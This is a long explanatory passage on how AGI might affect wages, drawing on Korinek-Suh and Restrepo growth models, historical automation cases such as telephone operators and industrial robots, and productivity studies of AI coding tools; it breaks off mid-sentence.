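Suppose there is always a tail of harder tasks, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year. Korinek and Suh compare this fraction with the rate at which capital can grow in the long run:

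(A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 18% a year

A is what a unit of capital produces in a year once machines can do everything. The other terms are people's impatience (ρ), the rate at which capital wears out (δ) and people's reluctance to let their consumption vary over time (η). With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the outcomes are:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
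|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Twice the automation rate |
| Between 9% and 18% | Twice the gap between 18% and the automation rate |
| Above 18% | None, after wages fall to the return on capital |

Faster automation is good for wages as long as the automation rate is below 9%, because capital is plentiful and too few tasks can use it. Above that rate, investment is too slow to supply the capital that automation requires.

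With these numbers, automation would have to run more than ten times as fast as Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate of 1.7% a year before wages stopped growing. But the 18% limit depends heavily on A, which nobody can observe today. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 a year instead of 0.5, the limit would be 8%.

If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. Korinek and Suh simulate this case with full automation taking either 5 or 20 years, the two ends of the range Geoffrey Hinton guessed for the arrival of AGI in May 2023. When it takes 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before the end of the period. When it takes five, they collapse after about three. With the paper's starting values, wages end up at about 36% of their initial level, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. Both timelines are assumptions,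 and the model can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

In two further simulations, some tasks remain that only humans can do. In the one that continues past trends, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year. In the other, machines quickly take over many tasks, but the harder ones take much longer to automate. Wages collapse at first, but by about year nine enough capital has accumulated that workers are scarce again and wages start to rise. A sudden fall in wages would therefore not show whether the loss was permanent. Because the scenarios differ, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that economic policy must be ready to adapt.

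Slowing automation would also prevent the collapse. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start holding automation back in year 14. Wages would then keep growing exponentially, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

The basic model has only one kind of worker. In a version by Korinek and Suh, workers differ in the most complex task they can do. As automation advances to more complex tasks, it reaches the limits of more and more workers, who then earn what a machine earns. The shrinking group who can still do more complex tasks earns more and more.

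### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, assumes that every kind of valuable work can eventually be done with a finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The first assumption makes it possible to automate all of this work, but not necessarily worthwhile, because compute used for one task is not available for another.

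He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow indefinitely only if the amount of that work keeps growing or its value rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, growing food, advancing science and defending a country. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays the same and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples. A bottleneck is close to what Jones and Tonetti call a weak link, except that it remains a bottleneck after machines take it over.

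Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. For example, if only people produced energy and compute did everything else, compute would keep growing while the supply of energy would not, so each extra unit of energy would become more valuable. Eventually energy would be valuable enough to justify using compute to produce it, however much compute that took. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so people may always do some of it.

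Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo is more cautious, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, and his lists of examples are only illustrations.

### Why the value of compute limits wages

Suppose an insurance clerk handles a claim that an AI system could handle with five units of compute, and AI systems already handle some of the claims. Each claim the clerk takes frees five units of compute for other uses. The clerk's work is therefore worth exactly what five units of compute can produce. The same reasoning applies to everyone whose work AI also does, so total output becomes a sum:

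output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace those workers) + output of supplementary work

In Restrepo's model, A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Before AGI, compute is of little use without people to do the essential tasks, and adding more of it makes workers more valuable. After AGI, extra compute adds to output without changing what a worker contributes.

In a competitive market, a worker whose job AI also does earns A times the compute needed to replace them. A worker who can do several kinds of work chooses the one that would take AI the most compute. AI doesn't do some supplementary jobs because the people in them earn less than the compute to replace them would cost.

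The effect of better algorithms on this ceiling depends on which kinds of work they improve. If every kind of work suddenly needed half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and wages would stay where they were. But if only claims handling needed half as much, the limit on claims clerks' pay would fall by about half.

Consider an economy with 100 workers, in which one unit of compute can replace one worker and adds $50,000 a year to output. Eighty people do work that AI also does, so they earn $50,000 each. The other 20 do supplementary work, say pottery, and earn $30,000. Compute now grows tenfold, and then tenfold again:

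| Units of compute | Output | Wage, work AI also does | Wage, supplementary work | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9.6 million | $50,000 | $30,000 | $4.6 million | 48% |
| 1,000 | $54.6 million | $50,000 | $30,000 | $4.6 million | 8% |
| 10,000 | $504.6 million | $50,000 | $30,000 | $4.6 million | 0.9% |

No one's pay falls, but labour's share of income drops from almost half to less than 1% because nearly all the new income goes to the owners of compute.

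The real economy is far from the bottom row. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. By his figures, computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 2007 and about 2023. At that pace, computers would match the brains in roughly 25 years, though AI may need far less computation than a brain to do a job, which would bring the crossover sooner.

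### Why average wages don't end up below their starting point

Restrepo's more hopeful result is that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before it. If they were lower, a small but representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI, work as people did before, and produce more than they had been adding to the AI economy. Total output would then rise, which is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. In the example above, the average wage after AGI is $46,000, so the average before AGI was at most that much.

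The guarantee applies only to the total, so some workers can lose as long as others gain more. Restrepo uses "before AGI" to mean an economy that uses no compute.

The same guarantee holds in Korinek and Suh's model. Once machines can do everything, their output formula is also a sum, A × (capital + labour), and in their table the wage is 1 both before any automation and after complete automation. The wage collapse they describe is a fall from a peak reached in between. Wages can fall this way in Restrepo's model too. People who do a bottleneck task that AI can't do earn extra because they are scarce, and they lose that extra pay when AI learns the last of their tasks.

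For someone with a job today, the peak is the more relevant comparison. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo. They point out that economies have already automated a good deal, and that it isn't clear that going from partial to full automation would make workers better off. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the value of what they add if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics.

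Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate whether economies have passed the point at which further automation lowers wages. They prove that the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker, and they find that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. More automation should therefore raise wages for now. By their estimate, the falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These findings fit the rising part of Korinek and Suh's curve and don't rule out a later collapse in wages.

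### Which path leads to AGI

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to AGI. On one, AI systems are capable enough to do the work but compute is scarce, so firms automate a task only when they can spare the compute. Total wages rise throughout, although pay for a particular skill falls for a while as AI takes over some of its tasks. On the other path, compute is plentiful and automation is limited by how fast algorithms improve. Firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and the pay of the people who did it can drop suddenly.

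Korinek and Suh's main model is closer to the second path, because what machines can do advances on a fixed schedule, whether or not capital is scarce. This is a large part of why wages collapse in the model. An extension requires compute to be built for each newly automated task. Wages then fall gradually as the compute is built, and recover once those tasks are fully automated.

Chip rental prices hint at which path the economy is on. When compute is the constraint in Restrepo's model, each unit steadily loses value as the supply grows. But the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in June 2026 that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than three years earlier, because smarter models had made its computing time more valuable. That looks more like the path on which the pace depends on algorithms. The price of one chip is weak evidence, though, and Thompson and colleagues expect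 capability to limit some tasks and compute to limit others.

Both wage results can change if AI also speeds up invention. In Restrepo's extension to science, better technology raises what workers produce as well as what compute produces, so the wage ceiling rises too. Suppose compute grows by 30% a year and ideas get harder to find at a rate that leaves technology growing by 10%. Output then grows by 40% a year and wages by 10%, so the labour share still goes to zero. Korinek and Suh also find that automated research makes wages grow again after a collapse. In their model, a feedback loop like Jones and Tonetti's makes output infinite in finite time. This doesn't happen in Restrepo's model because it takes the growth of compute as given.

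### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears about AGI with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, compute is limited, so it makes sense to use AI where its lead is largest and leave the rest to people. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives the example of an AI doctor that uses a gigaflop of compute to produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same gigaflop would produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

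The example shows that the doctor has work, but not what the work pays. If compute becomes so plentiful that some is left over for medicine after all the valuable engineering is done, an hour of the doctor's time is worth a fifth of a gigaflop, because the AI does five times as much in an appointment. She can then earn $200 if a gigaflop earns $1,000, but only $20 if it earns $100. She has a comparative advantage in medicine at either wage.

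Noahpinion expects the first case or better, arguing that the richer a society gets, the more it will pay for AI's best uses, which keeps raising the cost of using AI for anything else. In Restrepo's model, however, the value of a unit of compute settles at a fixed level unless technology improves, because compute spreads across all the bottlenecks and no single use can keep getting more valuable. Restrepo also points out that comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialise completely. In trade theory, a large enough country makes both goods, and its costs set the price at which the small country sells. People are in the small country's position after AGI, so AI's costs set the price of their work.

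### Land, energy and the subsistence wage

Noahpinion's argument holds only if the supply of AI is limited by something that people don't need, such as chips. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they competed with other uses for urban land and human time, and their owners got rid of them when motor vehicles appeared. People and data centres both need energy and land, so the post favours limits on how much of either AI can use.

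Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails when other resources are scarce, because the workers in his AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and power. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of both, and he shows that wages and rents together would not fall. Wages alone still could, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

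Korinek and Suh get a gloomier result when they rerun the scenario in which automation continues at its past pace, but add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarce, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. The fixed resource makes extra machines less and less productive, so investment eventually stops and automation outpaces the growth in machines.

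In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) argues that if AGI can replace any worker, building more of it is like adding workers, and each worker produces less when more of them share the same land. Before the Industrial Revolution, this kept most people close to subsistence, but wages had a floor because people who couldn't afford food died, which made labour scarcer. With AGI, the floor would be the cost of powering a machine, which could be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

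In Barnett's type of model, if land receives 10% of income, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital cuts wages by only 21%, and a thousandfold increase cuts them by half. Better technology could easily make up for this, since a 26% improvement would offset the tenfold increase. Barnett accepts this for the short run. He is pessimistic because he thinks invention must eventually run out, as even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. That is a good reason to doubt that wages can rise for ever, but it doesn't show when invention would run out. Barnett makes clear that he is guessing when he puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. These odds also cover only wages, and people could live on other income.

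### Work that people want other people to do

These models assume that AI can replace a person in any job at some price. Restrepo thinks this is true even of therapy, because enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. An AI therapist that was always available and knew its patient perfectly might need enormous amounts of it. Thompson and colleagues think sport is an exception, because spectators care about human struggle. They add that this wouldn't stop growth, since output can grow without limit as long as machines can do enough of the other work.

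Even if AI can do all work, a preference for work done by people could matter a great deal for wages. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards the "relational sector", which is work whose value depends partly on a person doing it, such as nursing, teaching, childcare and hospitality. As automation makes goods cheaper, people become richer and spend more of their income on such services. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts in spending between sectors. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to one made with AI.

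In the June interview with Patel, the economist Phil Trammell replied that a Mongolian economist of 1400 might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects AI to keep producing new goods in the same way. For a similar reason, a commenter on Imas's essay objects to using today's billionaires as a guide to future spending, since their spending shows what people do with more money when the available goods stay the same.

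Trammell's argument about the labour share seems stronger. Services grew in the past partly because machines couldn't provide them, so their growth doesn't show how much customers would pay for a person to do a job that a machine could do. Imas, who directs research on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, says nobody has collected the data to answer that. He also concedes that the labour share would go to zero if machine-made goods multiplied fast enough. He claims that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, which could be true even if the labour share fell well below today's.

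People might keep another kind of work because AI can't be trusted to do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) responds directly to Restrepo, arguing that the economy would suffer without human work. It warns that if firms expand AI work faster than people can check it, the economy fills up with output that looks useful but isn't, which erodes the capital stock. People would have to decide what AI should do, verify the results and take legal responsibility for them. In Restrepo's terms, verification would then be bottleneck work that compute can't do. The objection holds only while AI can't check other AI reliably and affordably, and by Restrepo's definition an economy in that position doesn't yet have AGI.

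### Robots and the supply of compute

AGI in these models can do plumbing and nursing as well as office work. Restrepo accounts for physical work by counting energy as part of compute and assuming that computers can control whatever machinery they need. But someone still has to build that machinery, which may take longer than adding compute. Barnett notes that the world's computing capacity routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be an enormous task. If factories and robots are slow to build, office workers could face the wage collapse years before electricians do, and many office workers would look for work in the trades.

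Thompson and colleagues doubt that even compute will grow as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms have more than compensated so far. From 2014 to 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware provided the equivalent of a 45-fold increase. But algorithms have limits too, and without progress in algorithms or hardware, using more compute means spending more money. Thompson and colleagues cite the computer vision study that Acemoglu used, which found that people would remain cheaper than AI for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

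Some of this evidence is out of date. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues argued that certain abilities might need far more compute, noting that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, was 16%, while the average person scored 62%. Later models have scored well above that human average. Costs also seem to be more than halving each year. Wabenga Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year.

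The long run that Restrepo describes may be too far off to guide decisions. After discussing his paper, one host of the podcast Empiricrafting raised from 70% to 71% his estimate of the chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI. His co-host didn't change his mind, because he thought what happens along the way matters more than where the economy ends up.

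## What past waves of automation did to workers

Growth models mostly compare an economy before and after a change, so economists study earlier waves of automation to learn how long workers wait for new work and whether the new jobs go to the people who lost the old ones. Some of the best evidence comes from the British industrial revolution, the switch to dial telephones in US cities between the world wars, and the spread of industrial robots since 1990.

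### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009) concluded in *Engels' pause* that Engels was largely right. Britain's output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose only 12%. The worst years were 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising 123% compared with 90%.

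Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new technology increased demand for capital, so the annual return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. In his model, property owners do the saving and fund investment from their profits. The capital stock did not catch up with what the technology required until about 1850, and wages rose in line with productivity only after that. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages similarly do worse when automation outpaces investment.

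Other historians blame factors such as poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen suspects these were incidental because his model reproduces both the stagnation and the recovery without them, though a model can fit the data and still leave out a cause.

Historians also dispute the size of the pause. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer national accounts and found that output per worker rose 38% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. Historians disagree far more about wages. The 12% figure comes from a series by Charles Feinstein. Allen's price index raises it to 18%, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5%, which would mean there was no pause. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher estimates.

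Crafts also disputes that capitalists gained at workers' expense. Allen calculated labour's share of national income from wages adjusted for the cost of living. Crafts instead adjusted wages for the price of what Britain produced, which is the right comparison when the question is how output was divided. The results differ because the prices of exports such as cotton cloth fell much more than the cost of living. The labour share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860 by Crafts's method, but fell to 44.4% by Allen's. Profits took a growing share in both cases, but in Crafts's figures this came at the expense of landowners rather than workers.

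Crafts thinks wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Output per worker rose by less than 0.4% a year in the six decades after 1770. The population was also growing three times as fast as before, which under earlier conditions would have cut wages by about a quarter by 1820. He considers the period a poor example of rapid labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share of income.

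This is a strong objection to using the period as proof that machines shift income to their owners. But workers waited a long time for higher pay. Even in the figures Crafts uses, average real pay rose only 11.6% between 1770 and 1820, and that average doesn't show the losses in trades such as hand weaving, which power looms replaced.

### What happened to telephone operators

The telephone exchange is a cleaner case because the machine did one job and was installed on a known date. In the early 1900s, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and almost all of them were young, white, American-born women. Dial telephones let callers connect calls themselves. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, which had been the largest employer in the United States, converted over half of the country's network to dial. It usually switched a small city all at once.

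In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dial telephone service by 1940. Because cities switched in different years, they could separate the effect of dial service from national trends. The number of young operators fell by 50–80% almost immediately after a city switched. Operator jobs were about 2% of those held by young, white, American-born women, but turnover was high, so the switch may have eliminated what would have been the first job for as many as 10–15% of these women in some age groups.

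The operators who lost their jobs were hard to trace because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to follow women from one census to the next. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods.

After a switch, women who had been operators in one census were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators in the next, ten years later, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Operators over 25 suffered most and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The study measured pay by what each occupation typically paid in 1940, so it misses pay cuts within an occupation. The averages also understate the harm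 to women who wanted a career at the exchange, because many of their colleagues would have left work within ten years anyway.

A 1933 government report described the first year after a switch. Of 78 displaced telephone operators surveyed in two cities, 18 were working for the phone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries. Many had been unemployed between jobs and earned less than before.

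Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in their employment rate, and the kinds of work they did changed as follows:

| Change after a city switched to dial | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working women who were telephone operators | −1.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Share who were typists, stenographers or secretaries | +0.5 points | +0.6 points |
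| Share who worked in restaurants | +1.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Typical pay of the occupations they held | −1.9% | −0.2% |

Shares have to add up to 100%, so the combined share of other occupations had to rise. But if women had spread evenly across the remaining jobs, secretarial work would have gained only about 0.2 percentage points and restaurant work less than 0.1. The older group moved mostly into office jobs that paid about as well as the exchange, while many teenagers took jobs waiting tables.

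The finding on total employment is less certain than the summary suggests. The best estimate is almost no change, but the margin of error is slightly larger than the number of operator jobs lost, so it is possible, though unlikely, that total employment fell by that full number. The study also found no clear fall in wages, but a change of 10% in either direction remains possible.

Cheaper telephone service doesn't explain any recovery in jobs, because AT&T typically raised its rates when it introduced dial. Dial also saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, so the productivity effect was small. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had never employed secretaries or typists, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as new work. Doctors, for example, began to hire medical stenographers. They may have wanted them earlier but been unable to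 compete with the telephone company for staff.

New demand did not appear everywhere. Young women's employment fell after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Job losses also tended to outweigh the gains in manufacturing cities, where most employers hired men.

### Industrial robots in the United States

Industrial robots are reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without a human operator. US firms added about one per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, and western European firms added 1.6. The car industry uses more robots than any other industry.

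Comparing places that have many robots with places that have few can mislead, because whatever led local firms to buy robots may also have affected jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, instead predicted how many robots each area would get from the industries it already had. In simplified form:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

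If carmakers employ 10% of an area's workers and add 20 robots per thousand workers, and no other local industry adds any, the area's exposure to robots is 2 per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo used employment shares from before recent advances in robotics, and measured the pace of adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States. If carmakers in several European countries buy robots, the likely reason is that robots have improved, rather than that a local American economy, such as Michigan's, is in trouble.

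The method assumes that nothing else hurt the same industries at the same time. A shock common to carmakers on both continents, for example, could distort the results. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this assumption and found that robot adoption was not strongly related to Chinese imports, offshoring or spending on computers, and that the areas that later became most exposed had followed the same employment and wage trends as others between 1970 and 1990.

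By one estimate, one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. About six people lost work for each robot. Some of them had worked in shops, construction and personal services, where demand fell because factory workers had less to spend.

Nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by an estimated 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%. The national loss is smaller than the local loss because people elsewhere buy the cheaper goods and share in the profits. That gain can't be observed directly, so the national figures depend on a model of trade between areas. By these estimates, all the robots added by 2007 lowered the national employment rate by only about a fifth of a point, although the loss was much heavier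 in the places most dependent on robot-using industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such harm from other machinery or from information technology, which suggests that the damage comes from replacing people at particular tasks rather than from new equipment in general.

Other studies of robots found better outcomes for workers. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages, though they reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. Feigenbaum and Gross cite studies of individual firms, including one from France by Aghion and colleagues, which found that automation can increase a firm's demand for workers. They also cite Anders Humlum, who found that the harm from robots falls mainly on older displaced workers.

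These findings may be consistent with the US losses. A firm that automates can lower its prices and take customers from rivals that haven't automated. It then hires while the rivals lay people off. A study of only the automating firm misses those layoffs, but an area-wide study includes them if the rivals are nearby. Evidence from whole areas is therefore more informative about the effect on workers in general than evidence from the firms that bought the robots.

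### How economists count new kinds of work

Lost jobs are easier to count than new ones, because new work often has no name at first. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as inventor of the aeroplane in 1910. The Census Bureau didn't add "airplane designer" to its list of job titles until 1950.

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured new work using the Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles. Census staff use the index to classify people's answers, and add titles when unfamiliar ones turn up. The researchers compared successive editions to date each addition. Fingernail technician, for example, appeared in 2000, and solar photovoltaic electrician in 2018. They estimate that most American workers are now in job specialties introduced after 1940.

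That share is approximate because the index lists job titles, not the number of people who hold them. New titles also often describe old work that has become more specialised or more common. For example, people did other people's nails long before 2000, but census staff added a title for the work only after the trade had grown.

To find out which technologies lead to new work, the same study compared the text of every US utility patent issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. A patent counted as automation if it resembled the tasks workers did. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched the work of mail handlers. A patent counted as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, meaning that it could make the occupation's output better or more varied. A 1999 method for strengthening fingernails was augmentation for beauty workers. A patent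 could count as both or neither.

New job titles appeared more often in occupations with more augmentation, while automation did not predict them. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. To test whether the patents caused these changes, the researchers used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and got similar results. Shifts in demand also affected new work. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new titles in the occupations it affected, and changes in the population's age led to new kinds of personal services.

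Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations, so someone who lost one such job could plausibly move to another. Since 1980 it has been mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has reduced labour demand more since 1980 than it did before, while augmentation has not raised it more. They caution that their patent measures are too crude to settle the point.

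Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that after 1987 new work kept appearing, but no longer fast enough to offset the work lost to automation. The shortfall added up to about 10% of labour demand over thirty years. They attribute the slower growth of employment to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, along with slower creation of new work and slower productivity growth.

### How far the past is a guide to AI

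John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" around 1930, and Wassily Leontief later doubted that new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that neither prediction has come true. The American debates of the 1930s and 1960s were never really settled, but faded when wars brought unemployment down.

The best historical argument for optimism is that employers find uses for workers who become available. Feigenbaum and Gross think the forces behind this are the same in any period. They add that each city's telephone operators lost their jobs far more abruptly than most workers will today, and that slower change gives young people time to choose other careers. The patent evidence also gives some reason for hope, because occupations with more automation tended to have more augmentation too.

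AI could still be harder to absorb because it affects so many kinds of work. When dial switching closed off jobs at the telephone exchange, young women starting work could become typists or secretaries instead, because the switching machines could not do those jobs. A young person who would once have started in customer service may find that language models have reduced hiring in other office jobs too. More jobs are also at stake. In the US, 19% of jobs have at least half their tasks exposed to AI. If firms eliminated only one in ten of those jobs, the loss would be about 2% of all employment, roughly the same as the operators' share of young women's employment.

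It is unclear whether AI will displace workers faster than earlier automation did. When a city switched to dial telephones, its operators' jobs ended overnight, but dial took two decades to reach half the network, and some operators moved away from cities that had switched. AI software can reach every city at once, so moving would help less. But a tool available everywhere doesn't replace anyone until employers reorganise work around it, and Jones's examples of electricity and computers suggest this can take decades.

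The most serious difference is that AI may also be able to do the new tasks. In all the historical cases, people could do the new work and the machines that displaced them could not. A dial exchange couldn't take a doctor's notes, and a welding robot couldn't install solar panels. Korinek and Suh expect people to lose this advantage once machines can do every part of a new job. There is no historical test of that claim, because no earlier machine could learn the jobs that replaced the ones it eliminated. History is a better guide while some essential work still requires people, as it does now.

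Even then, the people who benefit may not be the ones who lost their jobs. Robots mostly replaced factory workers when most new kinds of work were in the professions. A 45-year-old who loses a job to AI is like the telephone operators over 25, many of whom were still out of work years later, rather than the women who started work after dial service arrived.

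## Experiments and workplace studies of what workers produce with AI

Records of past automation show where displaced workers went, but only years later, and those machines couldn't write letters or computer programs. Researchers can measure much sooner how much more people produce with AI, which is one part of its effect. Growth models such as Acemoglu's depend on these measurements, and his came from early experiments that mostly timed people on single tasks. In 2026, researchers followed work from first draft to finished product and found that most of the gain disappears before the product is finished.

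### How researchers isolate the effect of AI

People who choose to use AI usually differ from people who don't. At a software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the first developers to adopt AI tools were already far more productive than their colleagues. In a simple comparison of users with non-users, that head start would have looked like an effect of AI. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random, so any large difference in output afterwards probably comes from the tool.

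Employers rarely assign AI tools at random, but they often introduce them to some staff before others. Researchers can then use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in output among workers who have the tool with the change among those still waiting. Suppose workers who get AI in March go from 20 finished jobs a month to 26, while those still waiting go from 20 to 22. Researchers would attribute four of the six extra jobs to AI and the other two to whatever changed for everyone, such as a busy season. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without AI. The estimate would be too high if the keenest workers adopted AI first and started working longer hours in the same month.

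Trials have a different weakness because they tend to recruit volunteers and give them short tasks with clear instructions. These tasks are easy to measure and probably easier to speed up than most work.

### From chat assistants to agents

The best-known workplace study is now mainly of historical interest. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages from 2020. The assistant suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues an hour. Novices gained the most, and the most experienced agents gained little, probably because the assistant passed on methods that the best agents already used.

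Other early results were similar or larger. Developers in randomised trials finished isolated coding tasks 21–56% faster with AI, according to He and colleagues' summary. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts most estimates between 15% and 50% across occupations that include law, consulting and writing. Nearly all of these estimates are for chatbots or for tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types.

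There are fewer trials of agents, which are AI systems that can edit files, run programs and carry out a series of steps on their own, and their results conflict. METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They still believed it had made them faster, which is a reason for caution about the time savings that workers in Denmark and elsewhere report in surveys. METR ran the trial in early 2025, several generations of models ago, with a small group whose familiarity with the software made outside help least useful. Demirer and colleagues cite two other studies of agents that found gains of 35–40%.

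A larger study followed 16,223 engineers at Microsoft and found that they submitted roughly 40% more code changes in the weeks when they used AI most. Heavier workloads may explain part of that increase, since engineers are likely to use a coding tool most in the weeks when they have the most code to write.

Experienced workers sometimes gain more from AI than novices do. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a program that recognises AI-written code to examine 80 million contributions to open-source projects from 2019 to 2024. It estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' output by only 3.6%, and that the gains went to experienced programmers. Programmers need experience to notice when suggested code is wrong, whereas support agents can send a suggested reply almost unchanged.

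### The company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally check before merging it into the shared code. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. A study by He and colleagues used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

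The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Very little of this increase came when the order went out. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more.

AI's contribution to the doubling is less certain. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares each developer with coworkers in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase. This could be too low because it excludes gains shared by everyone, such as those from AI tools that checked code for the whole company. But two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive people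 may simply use AI more.

The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't gaming the official target by splitting their work into smaller changes. New features and bug fixes both increased, so the extra changes weren't just routine upkeep. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in the number of changes. These figures don't show how useful the additional code was.

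Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests rose about 1.7-fold. If the extra spending produced all the extra pull requests, each extra one cost about $45 in AI fees, not counting anyone's time.

Much of that time was the reviewers'. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company relied increasingly on software to check the work:

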